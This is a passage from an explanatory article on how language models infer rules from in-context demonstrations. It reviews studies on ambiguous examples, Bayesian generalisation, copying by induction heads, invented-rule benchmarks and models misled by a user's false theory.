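| Contains a certain word | 97.8% | 68.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Final punctuation | 99.1% | 85.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 50.5% |

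Three of the four hints for topic almost completely reversed the model's preference for sentiment. The model could clearly sort reviews by topic, and had used sentiment only because no hint pointed to topic. The answer names are a slightly stronger hint than they appear, because the researchers also put the question "Source?" before them.

After the swap in the punctuation test, eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, while the punctuation rule fitted all of them. The model still went by sentiment on 98.0 percent of the queries. Unlike the other results, this was an error, because the prompt was no longer ambiguous. The model may have had a strong bias towards sentiment or trouble detecting the last character of a text. Si and colleagues found that features unrelated to meaning were generally hard to steer towards.

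An instruction can work less well than other hints. With davinci, the instruction to go by topic raised the share of answers that followed sentiment from 56.1 to 77.6 percent, whereas the answer names cut that share to 1.0 percent and the swapped examples cut it to 0.3 percent. A model without instruction tuning may treat an instruction as more text to continue.

### Word order or sentence structure

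Sometimes the examples in a prompt fit two rules, but common knowledge excludes one of them. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama families on grammatical cases of this kind in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. In one task, the demonstrations turned statements into questions. "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" became "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" The rule could be to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which requires analyzing the sentence's structure, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first.

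The two rules give different questions for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?", which is ungrammatical. A second task was to change verbs from past to present tense. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", the verb should become "entertains" to agree with "yak", but a model that goes by the nearest noun would write "entertain" to agree with "ravens".

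The researchers tested each task with 100 ordinary queries and 100 diagnostic ones, using up to eight demonstrations per prompt. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly even on the ordinary queries, so we can't tell from their diagnostic scores which rule they preferred. The other models learned the tasks, but their accuracy on the diagnostic queries varied widely.

Size did not explain the variation well. CodeLlama, with 34 billion weights, clearly beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on questions and roughly matched it on tense. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was code-davinci-002, which was trained on a large amount of code. Mueller and colleagues conclude that training on code helps models pick up structure. That is plausible, since code is full of nested structures, but the models also differed in other ways. CodeLlama, for example, had extra training on demonstrations written by people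 and models. The researchers also report a preliminary finding that text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did well on ordinary queries but did worse on diagnostic ones than models trained on human demonstrations.

Moving the first auxiliary is a mistake in a way that sorting reviews by topic is not. The prompt alone doesn't rule it out, but a model trained on a vast amount of English has good reason to expect the question to follow English grammar. If the task had used an invented language, either rule would have been a reasonable guess.

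### A rule or a resemblance

A model might also answer by comparing the query with each example instead of using a general rule. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that distinguishes the two. For example, the prompt might label a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "wug", then ask about a blue circle. Only colour predicts every label, so a model that has learned the colour rule answers "wug". A model that relies on resemblance gives each answer half the time, because the blue circle shares its shape with one "dax" and its colour with the "wug".

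Small networks trained from scratch on artificial data relied entirely on resemblance when the examples were in the prompt, but followed the rule when they had learned the same examples through training. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when the examples were in the prompt. A version with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on resemblance.

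The researchers first tested whether the language model already favoured colour or shape. In control prompts where both features predicted the labels equally well, the 70-billion-weight model relied on colour more often. They then measured how much more often it relied on a feature than in these prompts when the examples supported only that feature.

Chan and colleagues suggest that models acquire their preference for rules from language itself, which is full of rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up. As a partial check, they trained one of the small networks on sequences that required a rule, and it then applied rules to new examples in its prompt. This shows that training data can create the preference, but not that natural language created it in the large model.

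Answering "dax" isn't strictly an error in this test either. The rule "wug only if blue and square" fits all three examples and gives "dax" for the blue circle. A reasoner that considered this rule and the colour rule equally likely would split its answers evenly, and so would one that went by resemblance. The test therefore measures how strongly a model prefers the simpler rule, but an even split doesn't show whether the model weighed rules or went by resemblance.

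*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with several models on the number game, a long-standing experiment on how people form concepts. Participants see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong too, as *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes it. OpenAI's o1-mini relied heavily on rules and showed little sign of generalising by similarity, whereas people had a more flexible sense of number and needed fewer examples. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised more weakly, without a systematic pattern of rules or ranges, so newer models do not necessarily prefer rules.

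A prompt can also mix ambiguous and unambiguous examples. One set of English-French word pairs in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes "menu: menu", which fits both translating and copying, and "soldier: soldat", which rules out copying. Similarly, 大学 means "university" in both Japanese and Chinese, but 玉ねぎ ("onion") is only Japanese. A model that weighted its examples by how well they distinguish between possible rules would ignore "menu" and rely on "soldier".

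Tong and colleagues found that such revealing examples had an advantage over ambiguous ones with a 235-billion-weight Qwen model. The advantage also held for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

### How someone chose the examples

Two rules that fit the same examples need not be equally probable. The standard argument for this comes from the psychology of generalisation. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) describes a doctor judging which hormone levels are healthy and a robin judging which worms are good to eat. Both have seen a few cases with some property and must work out which other cases have it.

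The learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each candidate rule h. After the examples D, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′),

where the sum covers all the candidate rules. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of getting these examples if h is the true rule. To compare two rules, it is enough to multiply their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods:

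P(s | D) / P(r | D) = [P(s) / P(r)] × [P(D | s) / P(D | r)].

Let r be "multiple of 3" and s be "multiple of 6", and suppose a prompt shows 12, 18, 30 and 42 with the answer yes. Both rules fit. There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100 and 16 multiples of 6. If someone drew the four numbers at random from all the yes cases, with repeats allowed, each had a probability of 1/33 under r and 1/16 under s. The likelihood ratio is

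(33/16)⁴ ≈ 18.

The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by about 18 to 1, because four even numbers in a row would be unlikely if the true rule were "multiple of 3". With eight such examples, the ratio would rise to about 327 to 1.

Now suppose someone picked the four numbers without regard to their answers and then labelled them. The choice of numbers was equally likely under both rules, and under either rule all four answers must be yes. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the examples don't favor either rule, and the choice between them depends only on the prior. The lack of odd multiples of 3 has nothing to do with the rule, even if it looks suspicious, because the same numbers would have been picked whichever rule was true.

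Examples with the answer "no" also affect which rule is better supported. Up to 100, 67 numbers get a "no" under "multiple of 3" and 84 do under "multiple of 6". If someone drew the "no" examples at random from these numbers, each one that fits both rules would favour the broader rule, "multiple of 3", by 84/67, or about 1.25 to 1. Four of them would reduce the advantage of "multiple of 6" from 18 to about 7.

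The table applies this to the query 15, for which the answer is yes only under the broader rule. It assumes that these two rules are the only candidates.

| How the examples came about | Chance that 15 is a yes, equal priors | Chance that 15 is a yes, prior of 10 to 1 for "multiple of 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Four yes examples, drawn at random from the yes cases | 5% | 36% |
| The same, plus four no examples drawn at random from the no cases | 12% | 58% |
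| Numbers picked without regard to their answers | 50% | 91% |

The same eight examples can thus justify either answer, depending on how they got into the prompt and on what the reader believed beforehand.

By contrast, a tester who builds a skewed set deliberately chooses numbers on which the two rules agree. If the tester would have chosen from the same numbers under either rule, the likelihood ratio is again 1. But the prompt does not state how the numbers were chosen. A model that treats them as random draws should answer no for 15, which would be sound reasoning from a false assumption about the examples.

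Psychologists call the advantage of the narrower rule the *size principle*. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested it on a varied collection of datasets and found broad support. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people applied it inconsistently when extending a property from some cases to others, even when told explicitly that the examples came from cases with the property. They followed it less often when the examples came about in another way or when nobody specified how.

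With more than two candidate rules, the probability that 15 is a yes is the sum of the probabilities of all the rules that 15 fits. If one rule has most of the probability, the learner's answers look rule-based. If the probability is spread across many rules, a number that fits more of them gets a higher probability, and the answers look more like judgements of similarity. Bayesian reasoning can therefore produce both patterns that Chan and colleagues set out to distinguish.

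### When the frequency of an answer is evidence

The same question applies to a prompt with five yes examples and one no. If the examples and the query come from the same source, the mix says something about the query. Suppose a reader starts with no idea how common yes is and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After k yeses in n examples, the probability that the next case is a yes is

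(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which for five out of six is 6/8, or 75 percent. A reader who is unsure of the rule should take this into account. If the features of the number 7 alone would suggest a 30 percent chance of yes, the odds of 3 to 7 should go up by a factor of 3, to 9 to 7, which is a 56 percent chance. A reader who is sure of the rule can ignore the frequency, since 7 is not a multiple of 3 however many yeses came before it.

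If the tester decided in advance to include five yeses and one no, the mix is no evidence about the query's answer, and the chance should stay at 30 percent. In many tests, the tester also chooses queries so that half the answers are yes and half are no. A model that treats the examples as a fair sample will then show majority-label bias and lose accuracy. It gets one query at a time, so it cannot learn that the queries are balanced.

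In ordinary use, it is often reasonable to assume that the examples are a fair sample. If someone pastes in the last six decisions on insurance claims and asks about the seventh, those decisions give real information about how often the answer is yes. Examples written to illustrate a rule don't give that information.

### Coin flips

Coin flips provide a simple test of whether models use frequency correctly, because the frequency is the only thing to learn and the right prediction is known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities that small open models assigned to "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". With no example flips in the prompt, every model gave heads the higher probability, some by a wide margin.

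The researchers then told the models how biased the coin was, for example that it landed on heads 20 percent of the time. Models without instruction tuning largely ignored this and kept assigning heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100 percent. Showing a list of flips worked better than stating the bias. As few as three flips brought predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, although some error remained after 100. In a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models were no better at this.

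To see how the models updated, the researchers used a sequence in which the coin changed halfway, from 75 percent heads to 25 percent. Ordinary Bayesian updating keeps a count of heads and a count of tails and adds 1 to the appropriate count after each flip. The models' predictions fitted better when both counts first shrank by a factor γ:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip was heads, otherwise + 0,

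and likewise for tails. A γ of 1 gives every flip equal weight. A smaller value makes the older flips fade, so that the flips in a long sequence carry a total weight of only 1/(1 − γ).

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount on older flips as slight and conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way, with most of the error coming from their initial lean towards heads. The fitted values suggest a heavier discount. For Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.88, which gives all past flips together the weight of about eight flips. For its instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, or about two flips. A model that discounts this heavily mostly follows the latest results, which would appear as recency bias in a prompt with demonstrations. Discounting old flips is sensible if a coin might change, though, and this coin did change halfway.

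In a larger test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with 25, 50 and 75 percent heads, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100 percent. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50 percent.

The wording of the question may explain some of this overshooting. The researchers asked the model to predict the next flip and took its probability for heads as its estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands on heads 75 percent of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on heads may have estimated the bias correctly and be predicting the more likely outcome. Asking for the percentage of heads would avoid this problem. The same problem matters in tests of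 demonstrations, where a modest and justified lean towards yes can turn into a yes on every unclear query.

### Are these models Bayesian at all?

The strongest objection to the Bayesian account concerns order. The order of independent flips carries no information, so a Bayesian reasoner would make the same prediction however they were arranged. It would also learn nothing from flips it made up itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the second point in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They gave models 50 results with two possible values, let them generate more, and checked whether the models' average predictions drifted as the generated results accumulated.

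When the models generated 25 results, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more frequent with 100 results. Most of the models also failed a version with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with short descriptions of patients. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They give the example of a drug trial in which a model fills in missing patients' results. The trial's conclusion could depend on which patient the model filled in first, although the order has no medical meaning.

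Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects the models and measure how much it worsens their predictions. They scored predictions in bits, where lower is better. The best possible prediction of a fair coin scores one bit per flip. After 256 observations with two possible values, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.020 bits per prediction worse than an ideal reasoner, and a 14-billion-weight one scored 0.011 bits worse. The researchers had blended the models' predictions with a small amount of random guessing so that one overconfident error would not dominate the score.

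Both findings can be true, because a model can break the rules of Bayesian reasoning and still predict almost as well as a reasoner who follows them. But 256 observations are far more than most prompts contain, and with so many the prior barely matters. When the examples fit both "multiple of 3" and "multiple of 6", the prior alone may determine which rule the model favors, so good predictions about long sequences are little evidence of how it handles that case.

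The studies also differ on whether scale helps. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities on new evidence more consistently with Bayes' rule. But in the coin-flip results, size made little difference in one model family and led to overshooting in others.

Language models that behave like Bayesian learners may still reach their answers in a different way. For years, the best models of how people learn logical rules were Bayesian programs with a built-in stock of concepts such as "and", "or" and "not". *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* found that language models match people's answers at least as well as these programs. But the language models made different predictions about which rules people had inferred, so they probably weren't using the same procedure.

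In the most recent work, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models all the information needed to calculate exact probabilities. They invented families of proteins and told the models how common each of eight classes was and how likely each experiment was to give each result. The models then had to update their probabilities as results came in. When they had to answer immediately, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule. The newer ones often picked the right class but assigned it too much or too little probability. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, they calculated the probabilities almost exactly, with only arithmetic errors remaining.

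A typical prompt with demonstrations doesn't include the candidate rules, their initial probabilities or where the examples came from. A model that could do the calculation perfectly would still have to guess all three.

### When "misled" is a fair verdict

Whether a model is wrong about 15 depends on the rest of the prompt. The table starts from the earlier set, which labels 12, 18 and 30 yes and 7, 10 and 25 no.

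| Prompt | Status of the answer "no" for 15 |
|---|---|
| The six examples alone | a preference |
| A statement that someone drew the yes and no examples at random from all such cases up to 100 | the better-supported answer, unless the prior strongly favours "multiple of 3" |
| A statement that someone picked the numbers without regard to their answers | still a preference, as only the prior decides |
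| The same statement, and a prior of 10 to 1 for "multiple of 3" | an error |
| A further example, 9, with the answer yes | an error, if "multiple of 3" and "multiple of 6" are the only candidates |
| An instruction that yes means "multiple of 3" | an error |

If a tester skewed the examples on purpose, the second statement would be false, so an honest tester can't use it. The last row tests only whether the model can apply the rule. The fourth row is the hardest of the fair tests, because the model has to recognise that the examples don't distinguish between the rules, and then go back to the prior.

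When the answers in the examples are skewed, the tester needs to say whether the queries have the same mix of answers. The tester could write in the prompt that the five yeses and one no were chosen deliberately and that half of all queries have the answer yes. If the model still favours yes, it has made an error. Without that statement, favouring yes may be a reasonable use of the evidence.

By this standard, Hindsight Neglect was a fair test, because the question was whether the person had made the right decision, and a bad bet that wins by luck is still a bad decision. The original choice between sentiment and topic was not a test of error, and Si and colleagues did not present it as one.

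A statement in the prompt makes the verdict fair, but the model may not use the statement. Models without instruction tuning did not use the information about the coin, and davinci relied on topic less after being instructed to go by topic. An experimenter can check whether a statement has an effect by running the same queries with and without it. If the answers don't change, the model either didn't use the information or had already assumed it.

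A tester can also ask the model for the probability of each rule, but the answers can depend on whether the questions are in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events. When each question was in a separate chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and type of contradiction. When the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10 percent. A model may therefore state one probability in one conversation and rely on a different one in another, so the tester should ask about both rules and pose the query in the same conversation.

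A useful comparison would be to give people exactly the same prompt, including the statement about how the examples came about. Fernbach's participants did not use such a statement consistently, so a model that fails to use it may be making a mistake that people make too.

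## Inferring an unfamiliar rule or copying the examples

Sentiment, topic and "multiple of 3" all appear in training text, so a model may favour one of these rules before it reads any demonstrations. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a rule, such as one that turns "zud" into "zud-or-um", so that the demonstrations are the model's only evidence of the rule.

The answer, or most of it, often appears earlier in the prompt, so a model that repeats what it has read will sometimes be right by luck. For example, a model that copies 39 in Repetitive Algebra is right by luck.

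### Attention heads that copy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a type they called *induction heads*. When a token appears again in the prompt, an induction head predicts the token that followed it earlier.

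*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At the start, B and the second A have no information in common. A head in the first layer copies the identity of the first A into the model's representation of B, which then records that A came before B. A head in the second layer, working at the second A, can then use that information to find B and raise its probability as the next token.

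*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, summarises the evidence that these heads matter. Disabling them weakened in-context learning in small models with only attention layers. The heads also appeared abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

Even small models rely on more than induction heads to complete a repeated sequence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports tests on small open models in which researchers switched off the strongest induction head and measured how well the model still completed such a sequence. Switching off the same layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately, reduced performance as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block.

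Models also tend to spread copying over many heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a random sequence of tokens repeated once. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights had 13 to 15 active induction heads on short sequences. Models with a purpose-built copying component had four and copied more accurately.

Copying of this kind could contribute to majority-label bias. Suppose a prompt has five examples labeled yes and one labeled no, with "Answer:" before each label. At the final "Answer:", a head that attends to whatever followed the earlier markers attends to five yeses and one no, regardless of the number in the query.

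### Repetition that feeds itself

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* measures copying by the probability a model gives to repeated text. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to "A" after the next "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats greatly raised the probability of a sentence in every OPT and LLaMA model tested, even when the sentence was a string of random words.

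The effect also appears when the sentences match only in part. The researchers kept two tokens fixed and replaced all the others with new random ones in each repeat. The first fixed token still came to predict the second, whose probability rose from 0 to about 0.4 when the two were side by side and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of how many. The effect was stronger in larger models.

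The likely cause is that ordinary text repeats itself. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text learns to give higher probability to words that have already appeared.

Copying from the demonstrations in a prompt is partly useful. LLaMA-65B learned the answer format from the text repeated across the MMLU examples. When the researchers masked the questions and options, the model remained just as likely to answer with a letter from A to D. Replacing the option letters or the "Answer:" marker made it much less likely to do so.

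But repetition also affects which letter the model chooses. The researchers rearranged the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always D. In the test questions, each letter was correct equally often, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Demonstrations | Right when the answer is D | Right when it is A, B or C | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
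| None | 52.3% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Five, with mixed answers | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| Five, all with answer D | 77.2% | 58.1% | 62.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than half a point, even though the model had moved strongly towards D, because the gain on D almost cancelled the losses on the other three letters.

### A copied ending or a composed one

To tell copying from inference, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built diagnostic queries from made-up words. A typical prompt shows that "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It then gives three of the four possible combinations:

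| Phrase | Answer |
|---|---|
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The rule gives "wug-or-nak". The closest example is "big one zud", and a model that reuses that example's endings answers "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't memorise them.

If p_copy and p_rule are the probabilities the model gives to these two answers, its preference for copying is

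P(copy) = p_copy / (p_copy + p_rule).

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. A model's size did not determine its group. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B composed the right form.

The researchers then blocked each model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. In the copying models, blocking the -um of the closest example changed the preference most, while in the composing models, blocking the word "many" in the query had the larger effect. Blocking attention gives better evidence than accuracy alone because it identifies which part of the prompt the answer depended on.

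OLMo-2-7B, an open model, has published snapshots from throughout its training, which allowed the researchers to date each change.

| Training text so far | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion tokens | "many" in the query begins to matter more than the closest example's ending |
| about 1.5 trillion | picks the right form out of four more often than chance |
| about 3.6 trillion | writes the right form without seeing any options |

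On a second set of items, the middle change came at about 1.8 trillion tokens. For hundreds of billions of tokens before that, the model could already recall each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt but could not form the missing one. Many models never reach the later stages. Of 16 published training runs from various developers, only four ended above the researchers' accuracy threshold.

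Yang and colleagues tested whether copying was all that stopped the copying models from composing the answer. They continued training a small model while penalising ten copying heads for attending to the closest ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the right form.

Training on documents in the style of the test worked much better. When these made up 3 percent of further training, P(copy) in a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens, and the model eventually wrote the right form almost every time. Five larger models trained on the same kind of documents reached or neared the maximum score on the made-up words, but showed no overall gain on other tests of combining known parts. A high score on an invented rule may therefore reflect training on that format.

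### Succeeding without stating the rule

Another way to check for inference is to ask the model to state the rule. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this in Hero's Journey, the suite of text games mentioned earlier. In a typical game, the player must choose a weapon to defeat a guardian, and the demonstrations are accounts of earlier quests. A hidden rule links the guardian's class, such as ranger, and role, such as berserker, to the weapon.

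The rule takes four forms:

- **Additive:** class and role each add to the weapon's size.
- **Compositional:** class sets the size and role sets the colour.
- **Conditional:** class decides whether role sets the size or the colour.
- **Override:** class sets the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

Four more tasks use the same forms to hide a sequence of actions.

A player can make several attempts, so the success score rewards speed. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

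(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

which is 1 for the first attempt and 0 for the last. The success score is the share of games won multiplied by the average efficiency in those games. Separately, the model describes the rule in words, and another language model grades the description. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

A player can have some success without inferring anything. One who tried all n options in random order would score (H − 1)/(n − 1) on average, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The table compares this baseline with the published results. Each pair gives the success score followed by the score for stating the rule, both out of 1.

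| Rule | Random order | People | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-3.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.32 | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.47 | 0.85, 0.47 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Compositional | 0.23 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.93, 0.60 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Conditional | 0.29 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.35, 0.00 | 0.38, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.00 |
| Override | 0.36 | 0.78, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.42 | 0.70, 0.42 | 0.60, 0.00 |

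With the compositional rule, both GPT models did better than people, and GPT-OSS-120B stated the rule about as well as people did. With the conditional rule, no model did much better than random order, and two of the three models in the table scored zero for their descriptions of the rule.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how much of the rule the demonstrations revealed. On four of the eight tasks, success rose until the examples were just sufficient to determine the rule, then levelled off when they doubled the number of examples. This is what one would expect from a model that infers the rule.

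With the conditional rule, the models' success rate peaked when the examples were still incomplete, then fell as further examples made the rule clearer. It followed the chance that a model copying a weapon at random from the demonstrations would pick the right one. If only one weapon is right, that chance is 1/2 when the examples show two weapons and 1/6 when they show six.

A model that describes the rule poorly may still have one. Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 on the override task, well above the baseline, without ever describing the rule correctly. It may have used a partial pattern it could not put into words, or copied weapons from similar guardians. The rank correlation between success and stating the rule was higher among the seven human participants (0.85) than among the models (0.54), though seven is a small group. The models were mostly small or mid-sized and had short limits on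 their replies, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Acting on a rule can also be harder than knowing it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when it only had to name the right sequence of actions than when it had to carry it out. A low success score in a multi-step game may therefore come from mistakes in carrying out the actions rather than from not knowing the rule.

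### Arithmetic with altered rules

A model can also copy from its training instead of from the prompt. *MatheMagic* creates an opportunity for this by altering the arithmetic of simple sums in one of nine ways. The usual answer to 123 + 10 is 133, but it becomes 1,230 if the plus sign means multiplication, or 138 if the rule adds 5 to every result. If the rule reverses the digits of every number, the sum becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and reversing that result gives 223.

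The table gives accuracy when the prompt contains examples but doesn't state the rule.

| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

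Models score close to 20 percent without examples because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer by coincidence. For instance, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. The two smallest models never scored above that level, so there is no sign that they learned from the examples. Removing the questions that ordinary arithmetic answers correctly lowered the 72-billion-weight model's score with 512 examples from 51.3 to 44.1 percent.

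Some wrong answers came from reasonable rules. The researchers had another model turn each explanation into a short program, then checked whether the program reproduced all the examples and the model's own answer. With one example, up to 59 percent of GPT-5's answers were wrong by the intended rule but passed this check. With 16 or more examples, almost no answers fell into this group, so the errors that remained were failures to find a rule that fits.

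A model might also fail because it dismisses strange sums as mistakes and falls back on ordinary arithmetic. To test this, the researchers made a second set of prompts in which every example followed a different altered rule, so that no single rule explained them. A model that treated all strange examples as noise would behave the same way with both sets. Qwen2.5-14B did not. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives a wrong answer, it used ordinary arithmetic this often:

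| Number of examples | Examples share one rule | Each example has its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| 64 | 14.5% | 44.5% |

So the model responded to the consistency of the examples, and noise can't be the main explanation for its errors. But the test covers only one mid-sized model, and even with consistent examples, the model used ordinary arithmetic on about one question in seven.

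The models learned the meaning of a new symbol much more easily than they learned a new meaning for a familiar one. When the researchers replaced the operators with letters, so that 5 + 4 became "5 A 4", the 72-billion-parameter model scored 99.6 percent with 512 examples. It scored 55 points lower when familiar symbols swapped meanings instead. An invented rule therefore tests inference most cleanly when its symbols are also new.

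The kind of rule also mattered. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5-72B applied the digit-reversing rule correctly 85.3 percent of the time when the prompt also stated the rule, but only 24.9 percent when it did not, so the model could use the rule but had trouble finding it. Writing results in another number base was hard either way, at 43.6 percent with the rule stated and 36.0 percent without.

Giving a model hundreds of examples often helps little. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict the output of hidden computer functions when given between 4 and 2,048 examples. For most of the models, accuracy stopped improving by 256 examples. Those models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the later GPT-5 made better use of long prompts in MatheMagic.

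### One demonstration of another rule

No single rule fits the examples in MatheMagic's inconsistent prompts. A prompt is harder for a model that copies its examples when nearly all of them follow one rule and a single example follows another. Such a prompt tests the effect of wrong labels rather than skew, but it shows how much one example can influence the model.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports such a test on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. In the other, they learned invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". One conflicting example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy dropped even when seven other examples supported the right rule.

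When the conflicting example turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer matched the result of the conflicting operation 81 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. How far accuracy fell also depended on the example's position in the prompt, which carried no information about the rule.

To follow the conflict, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each operation in the models' internal representations. Both the right and the wrong operation became detectable in the early and middle layers. When the researchers converted the representations at each layer into a prediction of the rule, strong predictions appeared only in the late layers. In the latest layer shown in the published example, the conflicting demonstration lowered the probability of the right operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from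 0 to 0.22.

The researchers propose that the models process both rules first and select one later. They found attention heads that fit each stage. Some, mostly in earlier layers, attended mainly to particular positions, and their output changed sharply when the example there was wrong. Others, mostly in late layers, supported the right answer less after a single conflicting example.

Switching off a few of these heads improved performance on the corrupted prompts, while switching off random heads made it worse. The largest relative gain was 11 percent, which would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to about 55.5 percent. For Qwen3-4B, no gain reached 2 percent. The heads contribute to the failure, but most of it remains when they are switched off. Ten of the 20 most affected late heads in Qwen3-4B were the same in both tasks, compared with four of the 20 most affected earlier heads, so the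 late choice may depend on a more general mechanism.

### A rule applied where it doesn't hold

A model can also infer the demonstrated rule correctly and then apply it to a question the rule doesn't cover. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench to measure this, with 3,500 questions built from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics.

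In one example, the user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which the force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time. Three worked examples follow this formula. The query describes a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, and asks for its "actual average net force". The two rules give

user's theory: 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons

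physics: 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

The benchmark counts 8 as right. If N_R is the number of answers that match reality and N_C the number that match the context, the main score is

Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C).

| Model | Matches reality | Matches context | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
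| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

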